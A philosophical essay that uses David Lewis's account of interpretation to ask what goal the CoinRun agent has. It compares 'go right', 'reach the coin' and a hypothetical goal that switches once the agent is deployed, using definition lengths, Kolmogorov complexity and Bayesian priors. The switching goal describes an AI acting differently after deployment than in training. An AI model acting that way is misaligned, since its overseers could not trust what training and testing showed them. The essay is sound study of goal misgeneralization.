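Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.999 per step, so a reward ten steps later is worth about 1% less. A ten-step detour then reduces the reward by about 0.1, ignoring any danger from enemies. This means q has to be below 0.01, and smaller still if the object is only a jump away, so an agent that was only fairly confident would stop and check.

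Charity allows for the agent's mistaken near certainty that the coin is at the far end, since in 100,000 levels it never had a chance to find one anywhere else. But the same levels also supported the generalisation that whatever looks like a coin is a coin. Both generalisations held in every level, so a moved coin is the first counterexample to one or the other, and the agent's history doesn't determine which it should give up.

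Attributing the goal "go right" to the agent also requires an assumption about its beliefs. Touching a coin ends the episode, so an agent that knew this and wanted to get as far right as possible would jump over any coin in its way. The CoinRun agent shows no sign of doing that, since it hits coins at least as often as a policy that can't see them. But it never had any evidence about what a coin does halfway along a level, so it plausibly doesn't know. It is easier to believe that an agent doesn't know about an effect it has never encountered than that it is almost certain a coin in plain view isn't there.

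If the mistaken-belief reading is right, CoinRun isn't an example of goal misgeneralization. The agent would have kept its goal but lost its ability to find the coin, which is a capability failure. Slides by Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose observations the researchers corrupted by changing the contrast. That agent still has the goal of going right but can't perceive the level properly. A defender of coin-seeking gives the same diagnosis when the coin is moved.

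Unlike the agent with the bad contrast, which fails in general, the agent in the moved-coin test still dodges enemies and clears obstacles, so any blindness would have to be limited to coins away from the end of the level. That isn't impossible, since nothing in training rewarded the network for detecting a coin halfway along, and it could have learned to respond to a coin and an end wall together as a single pattern.

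Shah and colleagues would have to decide whether such an agent is capable of the intended goal, because their definition of goal misgeneralization requires it. Their provisional test is whether the system would learn to do the task well with little further training, compared with training from scratch. Given the 2% result, the agent might pass. The test is useful for sorting failures, but even if the agent passed, we wouldn't know whether the extra training had given it a new goal or had taught an agent that always wanted coins to see them.

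### What the agent has in view

Lewis's principles of fit apply to perception as well as action. If round things before the eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. We should then interpret its usual effect on the subject's beliefs as adding the belief that something round is there. So an interpreter isn't free to give a subject whatever beliefs would make its behaviour sensible.

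*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) illustrates what a false belief can look like in a trained agent. The researchers built agents that could see only part of their surroundings, and had them play games in which objects sometimes swapped places. When a swap happened entirely outside an agent's view, the agent's internal state and next move did not change, which the researchers called a signature of false belief. The agents had also learned to expect occasional swaps, and they corrected their course later.

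CoinRun has some episodes like this. The screen shows only the part of the level around the agent, so a coin far ahead is out of sight, and the original network can't remember one it has already passed. While no coin is on the screen, "it wants the coin and thinks there is one further right" is a good interpretation. That interpretation is harder to defend when a coin is visible and the agent runs past it anyway.

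Suppose a coin on a ledge puts the network into the same state as a coin by the wall. By Lewis's principle, we should say that the agent sees a coin on the ledge and believes there is one there. So q is close to 1, and running past makes no sense for an agent that wants the coin. The defender might answer that the agent sees a yellow disc and takes it for a decoy, believing that the real coin is at the end. This is consistent with everything the agent sees, but it requires the agent to distrust every coin it comes across except those in one place.

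The decoy story gets less plausible at the end of the level, where the agent can see that there is no coin by the wall. When the wall was permeable, the agent kept going right. Its experience might have taught it that coins lie next to the wall, but it had never found one beyond the wall, so if experience caused its mistake, we might expect it to stop where the coins had always been. This evidence is suggestive at most, because an agent that wanted a coin, found none at the wall and had forgotten the one on the ledge might reasonably look further on. Still, the decoy story now requires the agent to believe something like "the coin is to the right of wherever I am", and our only evidence for that belief is that the agent goes right.

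Suppose instead that a coin on a ledge has no distinctive effect on the network. Then there is no perceptual state to interpret, and Lewis's principle doesn't require the agent to believe in a coin it hasn't registered. If an agent wants coins, expects to find them to the right and is blind to them except at the end of a level, it will make the same moves as an agent that wants to go right. Whether the network is blind in this way depends partly on its internal states, and jbkjr and Langosco found hints that how it detects coins depends on context.

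Looking inside the network may not settle the goal either. In training, every coin was next to a wall, so the internal state that coins typically caused was also one that coins next to walls typically caused. If the network goes into this state only when a coin and a wall are both present, it's natural to say that it detects the combination, but one could also say that it detects coins badly. The perceptual requirement, which was meant to help identify the agent's goal, raises the same problem about what the agent perceives.

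### The ties that survive

We can rule out several goals without appealing to naturalness. "Reach the wall" fits the agent's behaviour worse than "go right", and so does "reach the coin" if the agent perceives accurately. The date-switching goal also fails unless the agent takes a moved coin as evidence about the date.

"Coin if it is at the end, otherwise right" does tie with "go right", and its disjunction counts against it. Naturalness also has to exclude the countless goals that differ from "go right" only over things that never show on the screen, which are the agent's version of Mary's kangaroo soup. (Williams argues that Lewis's quick argument for ties of this kind fails on the theory of rational choice that Lewis himself accepted, but that it can be repaired.)

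An interpretation on which the agent wants nothing, and so gives every world the same value, also fits any behaviour, because no alternative ever scores higher than what the agent does. Amin and Singh face the same problem with a reward function that is zero everywhere. They solve it by changing their definition of success, so that a learner may give an answer that allows any behaviour only if the agent really does behave arbitrarily. Naturalness can't rule out this interpretation, because complete indifference is hardly gerrymandered. Charity has to exclude it, on the grounds that an agent that gets past the obstacles in level after level is not behaving arbitrarily.

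The hardest ties to break are between simple goals. One example is the coin-seeker that can't see coins away from the end. Another arises if the engineers reverse the controls, so that the button for right moves the agent left. The network will press the same button as before, because it sees the same screen and has no memory from which it could tell that anything has changed. It may want to go right and have a false belief about the button, which would be fully excusable given its history, or it may only ever have wanted to press that button. The first reading seems at least as good as the second here, so we can't reject false-belief readings on principle.

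Some philosophers and engineers would leave ties like these unresolved. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that different attributions may give the same predictions in every situation we care about, and that there may be no ground truth about which is correct. Schwarz, in the blog post *Reference Magnetism*, doubts that such ties arise for words once we count all the facts about how people use them, and asks what would be wrong with indeterminacy if they did. Indeterminacy seems tolerable for the button and the direction. It is harder to accept for the coin, because engineers who think the agent wants coins will try to improve its eyesight, while those who think it wants to go right will try to change its goal. Neither goal is disjunctive, so we can use naturalness to choose between them only if we have a finer way to measure it.

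## Measuring naturalness by length of definition

Lewis suggested a finer way to measure naturalness. On his view, a few properties, such as mass, charge and the properties of quarks, are perfectly natural, and any other property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of these. Lewis says that defining cats, pencils and puddles this way takes a long chain of definitions, but that a completely miscellaneous class would take a far longer one.

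Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, illustrates the idea with a simplified definition of a hydrogen atom, borrowed from the philosopher Theodore Sider:

∃x ∃y (Ex ∧ Py ∧ Rxy)

A hydrogen atom can be defined as an electron orbiting a proton, though a full definition would also define protons in terms of quarks. Defining a water molecule takes this definition twice, plus definitions of oxygen and of the bonds between the atoms. To define "wooden", we would have to describe all the kinds of molecule in wood and how they fit together. That definition is longer, so being wooden is less natural than being a water molecule.

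Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, sets out what such a measure needs. It needs one official language, with words for the perfectly natural properties and some logical vocabulary such as "and", "not" and "all". A definition in this language has to pick out the right things in every possible situation, not just the actual one. The measure also needs a rule for calculating length. A simple rule is to count connectives, so "has positive charge and has a mass of one kilogram" scores 1 if both properties are perfectly natural.

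Suppose that "reach the coin" and "go right" fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well, as they might if the agent can't see coins placed anywhere but the end of a level. The goal with the shorter definition is then more natural, and if nothing else separates the two, it is the one the agent has.

### Counting terms

"Go right" needs a more precise definition before anyone can count its terms. *CoinRun* (2023) treats it as a reward of 1 when the agent first gets to the right of the level. The word "first" makes this definition longer, because the definition then has to exclude earlier visits. The counts below use "increase your horizontal position" instead, which needs no such clause and also suits an agent that runs on through a permeable wall.

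These counts are only illustrations. They include every word or symbol except variables and brackets, with "if ... otherwise" counted as one term.

Take first the vocabulary of a program that runs the game and keeps track of types of object and their coordinates. If the program has a basic test for contact, the definitions could be:

- Reach the coin: touches(agent, coin). This has 3 terms.
- Go right: x(agent, now) > x(agent, before). This has 7 terms.
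- Coin until deployment, then right: if deployed, x(agent, now) > x(agent, before), otherwise touches(agent, coin). This has 12 terms.

But perhaps the program has no such test and works out contact from coordinates. Reaching the coin then becomes

|x(agent) − x(coin)| < width and |y(agent) − y(coin)| < height

which has 17 terms, while going right still has 7.

The agent itself receives only pixels. According to *Procgen Benchmark*, the documentation for the set of games that includes CoinRun, each frame is 64 pixels by 64 and normally has the agent at its centre. A crude definition of touching the coin is colour(beside(centre)) = yellow, with 5 terms. When the agent moves right, the scenery slides left, so each pixel takes on the colour that its right-hand neighbour had a moment ago:

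∀p: colour(p, now) = colour(right-neighbour(p), before)

That makes 7 terms. Both definitions would need corrections, since enemies move and other things on the screen may be yellow. An older version of CoinRun painted the agent's velocity onto each frame. If a patch in the corner got lighter the faster the agent moved right, "go right" would be shade(corner) > grey, which has only 4 terms.

In physical terms, both goals concern numbers stored in a computer. The coin isn't made of metal, and nothing moves through space when the agent goes right. Let N be the number of terms needed to define, in the language of physics, what it is for a machine to store a given coordinate of a given object. N must be enormous, since the definition has to cover every machine that could run the game, from a laptop to a hall full of relays. Touching the coin involves four coordinates, so replacing each of them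 in the 17-term definition with N terms gives 4N + 9. Going right involves one coordinate at two times, which gives 2N + 1. The switching goal also needs a physical definition of deployment, of length D, which would have to cover engineers and their decisions.

| Base vocabulary | Reach the coin | Go right | Coin until deployment, then right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 4N + 9 | 2N + 1 | 6N + D + 11 |
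| Program with a contact test | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Program with coordinates only | 17 | 7 | 26 |
| Pixels | 5 | 7 | 14, if we add the word "deployed" |
| Pixels with painted velocity | 5 | 4 | 11, if we add the word "deployed" |

The switching goal is longest in every row because its definition contains both of the others and a condition. The pixel rows need the extra word because nothing on the screen indicates deployment. But which of the two simple goals is shorter depends on the row, and even on whether a programmer painted a patch in the corner.

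Lewis would accept only the physics row, where "go right" wins. I doubt that anyone should put much weight on that result.

If a definition may abbreviate "stored coordinate" and reuse the abbreviation, the lengths become N + 13 and N + 3. The two definitions then differ by ten terms, when each might contain billions, and a shorter way of defining contact could eliminate the difference.

The physical measure also favours some kinds of goal over others. A robot might pick real coins off a floor and always find them at the end furthest from where it starts. Getting further from a starting point can be defined in terms of distance and time, which for Lewis are close to fundamental, while a definition of coins would have to bring in metals, mints and money. If both goals fitted the robot's behaviour equally well, this measure would favour distance by a huge margin. It would give the same result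 for a person doing the same job, and in that case we would surely let the principle of charity overrule it.

### Adding up beliefs and desires

Lewis's presumption against unnatural contents covers beliefs as well as desires. Williams suggests ranking a whole theory of a language by adding up the scores of the meanings it assigns, and we can try adding up the scores of the agent's beliefs and desires in the same way. In the program with a contact test, "reach the coin" has 3 terms, but a coin-seeker that runs past coins also needs the belief that the coin is further right, x(coin) > x(agent), which has 5. The total is 8, so "go right" is now shorter, with 7.

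Adding the lengths favors interpretations on which the agent believes almost nothing, because every extra belief increases the total. Averaging avoids this fault, but the coin-seeker wins again, with an average of 4.

One could take it as a basic fact that some properties are more natural than others, without measuring the length of their definitions. Williams points out that a ranking of properties doesn't yet give a ranking of whole interpretations. Suppose three interpretations assign different properties to "rock", "tree" and "human". The first could assign more natural properties than the second to two of the words, the second could do the same compared with the third, and the third compared with the first. Then none of them is best. Definition lengths avoid such cycles because we can add them up and compare the totals, which we can't do with a bare ranking.

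### Starting from different words

The switching goal came last in every row only because every row started from sensible basic words. Goodman's symmetry appears in the counts if the basic words are instead "coight", meaning coin until deployment and right afterwards, and "roin", meaning right until deployment and coin afterwards. The switching goal then has one term, while "reach the coin" becomes "if deployed, roin, otherwise coight", which has four. "Go right" also has four.

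Lewis faced the same difficulty in his account of laws of nature, which says roughly that the laws belong to the simplest theory that is also very informative about the world. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) explains that we can make any theory look simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to things only in worlds where the theory is true. The single short axiom "Something is F" then implies the whole theory. Lewis's remedy was to compare theories only after writing them in terms of perfectly natural properties. Williams argues that eligibility follows from this remedy, because a theory of what people's words mean is also a theory, and it is simpler if it is shorter when written in those terms. Lewis therefore had a reason for the measure besides ruling out Putnam's interpretations.

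Which words seem basic to people depends partly on where they live. One thought experiment describes a planet with several green suns that are always in the sky and a blue sun that rises and sets. Diamonds there look green while the blue sun is down and blue while it is up, and people have an everyday word, "grue", for things that look this way. They can apply it without a clock, because they recognise diamonds by their hardness. The word picks out roughly what we call white, surfaces that reflect both green and blue light, even though it sounds gerrymandered to us.

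A follower of Lewis can accept this case, because Lewis's measure was never the length of a definition in our everyday words. The physics of reflection explains why diamonds belong together on that planet. It is hard to see what could similarly unify "coight", since no single feature of the levels produces both going for coins before deployment and going right afterwards.

Computer scientists have a measure of their own. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This also depends on the language, but a result called the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

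|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

To prove this, we can turn any program in V into a program in U by putting a translator in front of it. The translator has the same length whatever the program does. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator.

For very long strings c hardly matters, but definitions of goals may be short. Suppose "reach the coin" takes 40 bits in V, "go right" takes 55, and c is 1,000. The theorem then allows either goal to be shorter in U, because it guarantees the same order in both languages only if the gap is more than 2c, here 2,000 bits.

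Nor does the theorem protect the verdict against the switching goal, which is longer than its rivals by only one more short goal and a condition. It does protect the verdict against gerrymandering on a large scale. Take a goal that switches between the coin and the right-hand end over a million episodes according to a list of coin tosses. Almost any such list needs a program of about a million bits, and changing the language can't save more than c. A single switch at deployment isn't like this, so we can exclude it only by first choosing a vocabulary without words like "coight". (Williams mentions Kolmogorov complexity as an alternative to counting connectives and thinks the choice makes no essential difference to the argument.)

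### Numbers in place of dogs

Lewis had chosen his vocabulary, so he could answer that these other languages don't matter. In his main objection, Williams grants Lewis the language of physics but argues that the shortest interpretation may still be absurd.

The measure does count against interpretations made by altering the ordinary one. Suppose we let "Billy" name the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" name Billy, and adjust every predicate to compensate, so that "runs" applies to the Taj Mahal if Billy is running. Every sentence keeps its truth value. But we can describe the new meaning of "runs" only by adding something to the ordinary meaning, so if the ordinary meaning takes n symbols, our description of the new one takes at least n + 1. The switching goal counts as less natural for the same reason. Williams notes that this isn't guaranteed, because there could always be a shorter definition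 that nobody has thought of.

We can also construct interpretations without starting from the ordinary one. In 1949 the American logician Leon Henkin published a method for constructing, for any consistent theory, an interpretation that makes it true. Suppose a theory has two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". We invent a name for an example of each, say "Fido" and "Betsy". If "Fido" stands for the number 0, "Betsy" stands for 1, and "dog" applies only to 0, then both sentences are true, even though the interpretation contains only numbers.

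Williams applies this to all the sentences that a community regards as too obvious to question. If those sentences could all be true in a world with finitely many things, we can interpret them as being about finitely many numbers, and specify what each predicate applies to by listing the numbers. Together the lists would be immensely long, but they would have some definite length m.

A world could be exactly like ours from quarks upwards, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. The definition of "human" would be longer there, because it would have to start from a deeper level. Each further layer lengthens the ordinary definitions, while the list of numbers stays at length m, so with enough layers the list is shorter. People in that world would live just as we do, but the names they use for each other would refer to numbers. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. Worse, nobody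 knows how m compares with the length of the ordinary definitions in our own world, so for all we know we live in a Pythagorean world.

Drobňák replies that Williams confuses the arithmetical interpretation's fit with its naturalness. Its fit doesn't depend on physics, because it makes the same sentences true however deep physics goes. But its naturalness may still depend on physics, because naturalness is length of definition in fundamental terms. If the arithmetical interpretation is defined in mathematical words and the ordinary one in physical words, then comparing 2,000 connectives with 2,500 is like comparing one high jump in centimetres with another in inches. Drobňák concludes that we have to define both in the same terms. Numbers would then need physical definitions, which we could give only indirectly, through their place in some larger theory that also mentions physical things.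 Such definitions would probably be longer than the ordinary ones.

Drobňák is right that the comparison needs a common language, but that language could contain both kinds of word. Williams says in a footnote that the argument needs only a finite definition of the mathematical words that stays the same across worlds. Mathematicians can define numbers in terms of sets, with membership as the only non-logical term. If Lewis's official language includes membership, the list stays the same length and the objection stands. If it doesn't, Drobňák's reply seems right, because numbers would be defined in terms of physical things and their definitions would get longer along with all the others.

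Williams also considers ways of changing the theory:

- Some large-scale properties, such as those in biology or geology, could be perfectly natural. Definitions would then be shorter and wouldn't grow as physics got deeper. But we would have to change our whole picture of what is fundamental to solve a problem about meaning, and artefacts such as coins would still need definitions.
- We could measure length in some other language, such as English. Williams asks why it should be English and not French or Mandarin. If the French used "vert" for a slightly bluer range of colours than "green", this measure would wrongly pull its meaning towards green.

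The objection is weaker against goals than against words. It assumes that an interpretation only has to make a set of sentences true, and Williams doesn't claim that it works against Lewis's other account of language, which starts from conventions. An interpretation of the CoinRun agent also has to match the causes and effects of its states, and a number on a list doesn't cause a jump. But the growth of definitions still matters for goals. If physicists found a new layer beneath quarks, N would increase, and so would the gap of 2N + 8 between the two simple goals in the physics row, but nobody would conclude that the agent's desire to go right had become easier to attribute.

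### Rabbits and rabbit-stages

Lewis didn't expect naturalness to settle every case. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked why a word that people use when they see rabbits should mean rabbits, and not momentary stages of rabbits or undetached parts of them. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit-stage and some rabbit parts. Lewis says in a footnote that these alternatives "seem only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves", and he gives this as a reason to be unsure how much indeterminacy will remain.

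He had no objection to some remaining. Another of his examples, which comes from the philosopher Hartry Field, is the word "mass" in Newton's physics. Later physicists distinguished rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. What Newton said fits each of them about equally well, and Lewis takes the example to show that a word can refer equally to two candidates. Williams uses the same example to argue the opposite. Physicists now use "mass" for rest mass, which they find more interesting, and we want to say that Newton was talking about it all along. If so, something must have broken the tie, and naturalness is a good candidate. (Lewis gives the example before he introduces eligibility, so he may not have meant that naturalness couldn't help.)

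Suppose the two goals fit equally well, so that only eligibility can decide between them. If the best interpretation is correct by definition, then having a definition one term shorter should be enough to make a goal the correct interpretation. On this view, the agent wants either to go right or to get the coin, unless the two definitions are the same length.

This position is consistent, but it requires more precision than the measure has. "A little, if any" is a reasonable description of rabbit-stages because which definition is longer depends on what we take as basic. If rabbits are basic, a rabbit-stage is a momentary part of one and has the longer definition. But Lewis thought that a lasting thing is made up of its momentary stages, and if we start from those, the rabbit has the longer definition. The comparison between the coin and the right-hand end depends just as much on the starting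 point. A difference of one term can break a tie only if there is a fact about exactly which language and which way of counting are right.

Lewis could ignore small differences in length and still reject Putnam's interpretations, while leaving rabbits and rabbit-stages tied. Putnam's interpretations would in practice be much more than one symbol longer than the ordinary one, because exchanging Billy and the Taj Mahal would require defining both of them in the language of physics.

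Applied to the agent, the same policy counts one goal as more natural than another only if its definition is shorter in every reasonable vocabulary and on every reasonable way of counting. This sensibly ranks "go right" above the switching goal, but ranks neither "go right" nor "reach the coin" above the other. However, the policy relies on a judgement that "coight" doesn't belong in a reasonable vocabulary, and we can't reach that judgement by counting terms.

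It also leaves more indeterminacy than Lewis had in mind. He called indeterminacy moderate when the rival interpretations have much in common. It rarely matters whether "rabbit" means a rabbit or a rabbit-stage, because anyone who catches one also catches the other. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of a level have less in common, because an agent can easily get to the end without touching the coin.

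## Naturalness as a prior probability over goals

Lewis left the weights of fit and eligibility vague. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have to put numbers on both, which they can do with Bayes' rule. The likelihood measures how well a goal fits what the agent does, and the prior includes anything that favours one goal over another before the behaviour is observed. If natural goals get higher priors, the prior includes something like eligibility.

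### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues based their definition of goal misgeneralization on a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) for calculating whether it makes sense to treat a system as having a goal. It is easier to describe a falling stone with physics, because if we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it falls in a parabola. It is easier to describe the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as wanting to win, because that description is short and a mechanical one is a huge list of weights.

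In symbols, the averages for the agent and device hypotheses are:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

If we start with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). If it is an agent, the probability that it is pursuing R is p(τ | R) · η(R) / p_agt(τ), by Bayes' rule.

The likelihood p(τ | R) requires an assumption about how well agents pursue their goals. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They then average over every value of ε from 0 to 1.

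Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of rule-generated trajectories. In this table, a lower number means the hypothesis gives the trajectory a higher probability.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual square, with the goal moved elsewhere (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
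| Random moves from a new starting point, unless they meet a memorised path (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method works as intended here. The logarithms are natural, so the misgeneralizing trajectory is about eight million times more likely under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. The method classifies the system that wanders as a device.

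But this tests whether the system has a goal, and hardly tests the prior over goals. There was one candidate goal for reaching each accessible square and one for reaching the marked goal wherever it was, all with equal priors. The list left out gerrymandered goals such as "the marked goal until Tuesday, then the corner". Leaving them out gives them a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise, and so amounts to treating eligibility as all or nothing, as Merrill did.

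CoinRun has no obvious set of targets comparable to the squares of a grid. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior is hard to define, and they say that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### Some priors in use

According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Bayesian methods for inferring goals typically consider either a finite set of candidate goals or simple symbolic goals. The paper's own method infers goals written as Python programs that refer to the objects in a scene. This allows for many more goals, but someone must first divide the scene into objects.

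Another approach gives every possible reward function some probability. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the reward in each state an independent bell-curve prior centred on zero, on the grounds that it is safer to assume no reward where there is little information. This prior makes large rewards less probable, but it doesn't penalise gerrymandered reward functions, because rewarding two unrelated states is exactly as probable as rewarding two similar ones.

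Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that is closer to Lewis's use of definition length. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its prior probability. The weights depend on the programming language used for the descriptions, just as the length of a definition depends on the vocabulary.

They use a different prior for agents that can change goals. In one of their trajectories, a system heads for a magenta balloon and then turns towards a green one. If agents can't change goals, the device hypothesis explains this better than the agent hypothesis, with a score of 64.5 against 92.1 (lower is better). If agents can switch goals after t steps with probability 1/(t + 1), the agent hypothesis scores 30.3 and is by far the better explanation.

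This prior would be surprisingly kind to a switch from the coin to the right. CoinRun training lasted 200 million steps, and the probability of no switch in the second 100 million is exactly one half. Since both goals predict the same moves in training, an observer with this prior would think it as likely as not that the agent had changed its goal during that time. (This would be a change of goal, whereas Lewis's model, which keeps basic values fixed, has to treat it as one goal with two halves.)

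### Five moved coins

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that an observer gives "go right" a prior advantage of 1 bit (odds of 2 to 1) over "reach the coin" and 10 bits (1,024 to 1) over "coin until deployment, then right". After deployment, the agent meets five moved coins and runs past all of them. An agent that wants to go right runs past each coin with probability 0.9, as does an agent that has the switching goal and knows deployment has begun. An agent that wants the coin runs past each one with probability 0.1.

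| Moved coins passed | "Right" against "coin" | "Right" against the switching goal | "Coin" against the switching goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 512 to 1 |
| 1 | 18 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 57 to 1 |
| 3 | 1,458 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 5 | 118,098 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 115 |

Each run past a coin multiplies the odds against "coin" by nine, so five runs multiply them by 59,049, or about 16 bits. The runs don't change the odds between "right" and the switching goal, because both goals make them equally likely. After the third coin, the sensible but mistaken "coin" hypothesis is less probable than the switching goal. After the fifth, the observer is 99.9% sure that the agent wants to go right, and nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the switching goal.

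Evidence could outweigh the ten bits. If an on-screen cue distinguished the levels before deployment, and the agent fetched moved coins in those levels, each fetch would be nine times likelier under the switching goal than under "right". Four fetches would be enough, since 9⁴ is 6,561 and ten bits is a factor of 1,024.

The calculation assumes that each time a coin-seeking agent runs past a coin, the miss is independent of the others. Suppose instead that nine in ten coin-seekers collect every moved coin and the tenth cannot detect any. The probability that a coin-seeker runs past all five coins is then 0.1 rather than 0.1⁵. For an agent that wants to go right it is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the evidence favours "right" by only about 6 to 1. How strongly behaviour counts against a goal therefore depends on our assumptions about how an agent can fail to get what it wants.

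### Breaking ties and outweighing misfit

Eligibility could be a tie-breaker, which matters only when two interpretations fit equally well, or it could trade off against fit, so that greater eligibility can make up for a somewhat worse fit. Lewis suggests a tie-breaker in *New Work*, where the principles of charity select among interpretations that conform equally well to the principles of fit. In *Putnam's Paradox*, he says that eligibility and fit are both matters of degree and "trade off".

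The switching goal loses to "go right" whether the prior only breaks ties or is weighed against the evidence, but which of these it does can matter for the two simple goals. Suppose the evidence so far is neutral between them, and the agent then makes a small detour towards a coin, which is 1.5 times as likely if it wants coins as if it wants to go right. That is about 0.6 bits in favour of "coin". If the prior only breaks ties, "coin" now wins. If it is weighed against the evidence, the 1-bit advantage of "right" outweighs the detour, and "right" stays ahead by 4 to 3.

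If naturalness only breaks ties between goals that fit the behaviour equally well, one unexplained twitch could settle what an agent wants. This is hard to reconcile with Lewis's view that people are only roughly rational. Weighing naturalness against fit instead requires a rate of exchange between them. Under Bayes' rule, a bit of prior counts for as much as a bit of likelihood, but the observer chooses both the prior and the likelihoods. If the observer assumed a more reliable agent, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, each run past a coin would count for 6.6 bits instead of 3.2.

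A Bayesian trade-off is also difficult to use for Lewis's purposes because accumulating evidence outweighs a fixed prior. Orseau and colleagues point out that, with priors based on description length, the bias from the prior quickly vanishes as the trajectory gets longer. Lewis's interpreter knows from the start what the agent would do after every possible course of evidence. If we count each possible level as a new observation, a goal that fits even slightly worse at a steady rate will lose to its rival, however large its prior advantage. The trade-off then reduces to using the prior to break exact ties.

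We could avoid this by measuring the average misfit per level, which doesn't grow with the number of levels. But then we would again have to decide how much average misfit a given amount of naturalness can outweigh, which Bayes' rule wouldn't determine.

### Agents that may be irrational

The likelihood so far has been based on the assumption that agents mostly act in ways that get them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π.

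They were writing about human preferences, but the construction also applies to an agent that always goes right:

| Interpretation | What the agent wants | How it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | To go right | It plans competently |
| Indifferent | Nothing | It follows its policy whatever it wants |
| Greedy | At each moment, to make the move its policy gives | It takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
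| Anti-greedy | At each moment, not to make that move | It takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | Not to go right | It plans exactly as a competent planner would for the opposite goal |

All five produce the same moves in every possible level, so running the agent in new environments can't distinguish them, although it could distinguish the reward functions that Amin and Singh considered.

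One might hope that simplicity would pick out the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, and show that it doesn't reliably do so. Given any compatible pair, a short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn that policy into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair. So in any reasonable language, for some small constant c,

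K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

The reversed pair is about as simple as the intended one because it only adds two minus signs. The result still holds if the measure also counts running time, at least when planners can read the program that computes a reward function.

This does not show that the intended pair is less simple than the degenerate ones. The shortest program for the policy might work by planning a route to the right, in which case the indifferent pair would be that program with something added. If the addition took 20 bits, a prior based on length would favour the intended pair by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for people the intended pair is more complex. Specifying it requires deciding which of a person's habits are biases, such as letting an irrelevant number affect how much they will pay for chocolate, and these judgements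 vary between cultures and even within one person. The conjecture is less convincing for a network that plays one platform game, which has fewer habits to classify. Even so, the pair in which the agent wants not to go right is longer than the intended pair by only a couple of minus signs, which is a small margin for choosing between them.

The method for distinguishing agents from devices has a version of the same problem, because it averages over every ε from 0 to 1. An agent with ε near 1 nearly always fails to take the best action for its goal. Suppose a system in a corridor can move only left or right, and it moves right ten times. The average likelihood of these moves is 1/11 whether its goal is the right-hand end or the left-hand end, because an agent with the left-hand goal and a high ε would also keep moving right. With four directions the symmetry is weaker, since there are several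 ways to be wrong. Requiring ε to be below one half changes the odds to 2,047 to 1 in favour of the right-hand end.

That requirement is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, one about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want, and neither observation nor simplicity could have produced that agreement.

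### What Lewis's principles add

Lewis's swapping argument has a similar structure. The interpreter keeps the subject rational and changes the subject's beliefs and values together so that every action stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann keep the facts about the environment fixed and change the agent's competence along with its values. Both arguments show that an interpreter can compensate for assigning the wrong values by also assigning the wrong beliefs or competence.

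Lewis had already made normative assumptions that together deal with the pairs in the table. The Rationalization Principle excludes the anti-greedy and reversed interpretations, because on both the agent consistently acts against its own desires. It allows the greedy interpretation, because an agent that wants only to make each move it makes is perfectly rational. Eligibility counts against the greedy interpretation, because the definition of that desire would have to include the whole policy. The indifferent interpretation satisfies both principles, so charity has to exclude it, as before.

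Applying eligibility to the desire alone counts against the greedy pair, whereas a prior on the length of the whole pair lets a very simple planner compensate for a very complicated desire. But limiting the complexity of the reward function isn't enough by itself, as Armstrong and Mindermann observe, because an agent that wants nothing has the simplest reward function.

Facts about the inside of the agent can also help us choose between rival goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting very confidently. Alice has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. These desires are opposites in this hand, but calling fits both. If we could read Alice's algorithm and found that it estimated her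 chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If it estimated her chance from Bob's manner and called when that chance was below one half, we would conclude that she wanted him to win.

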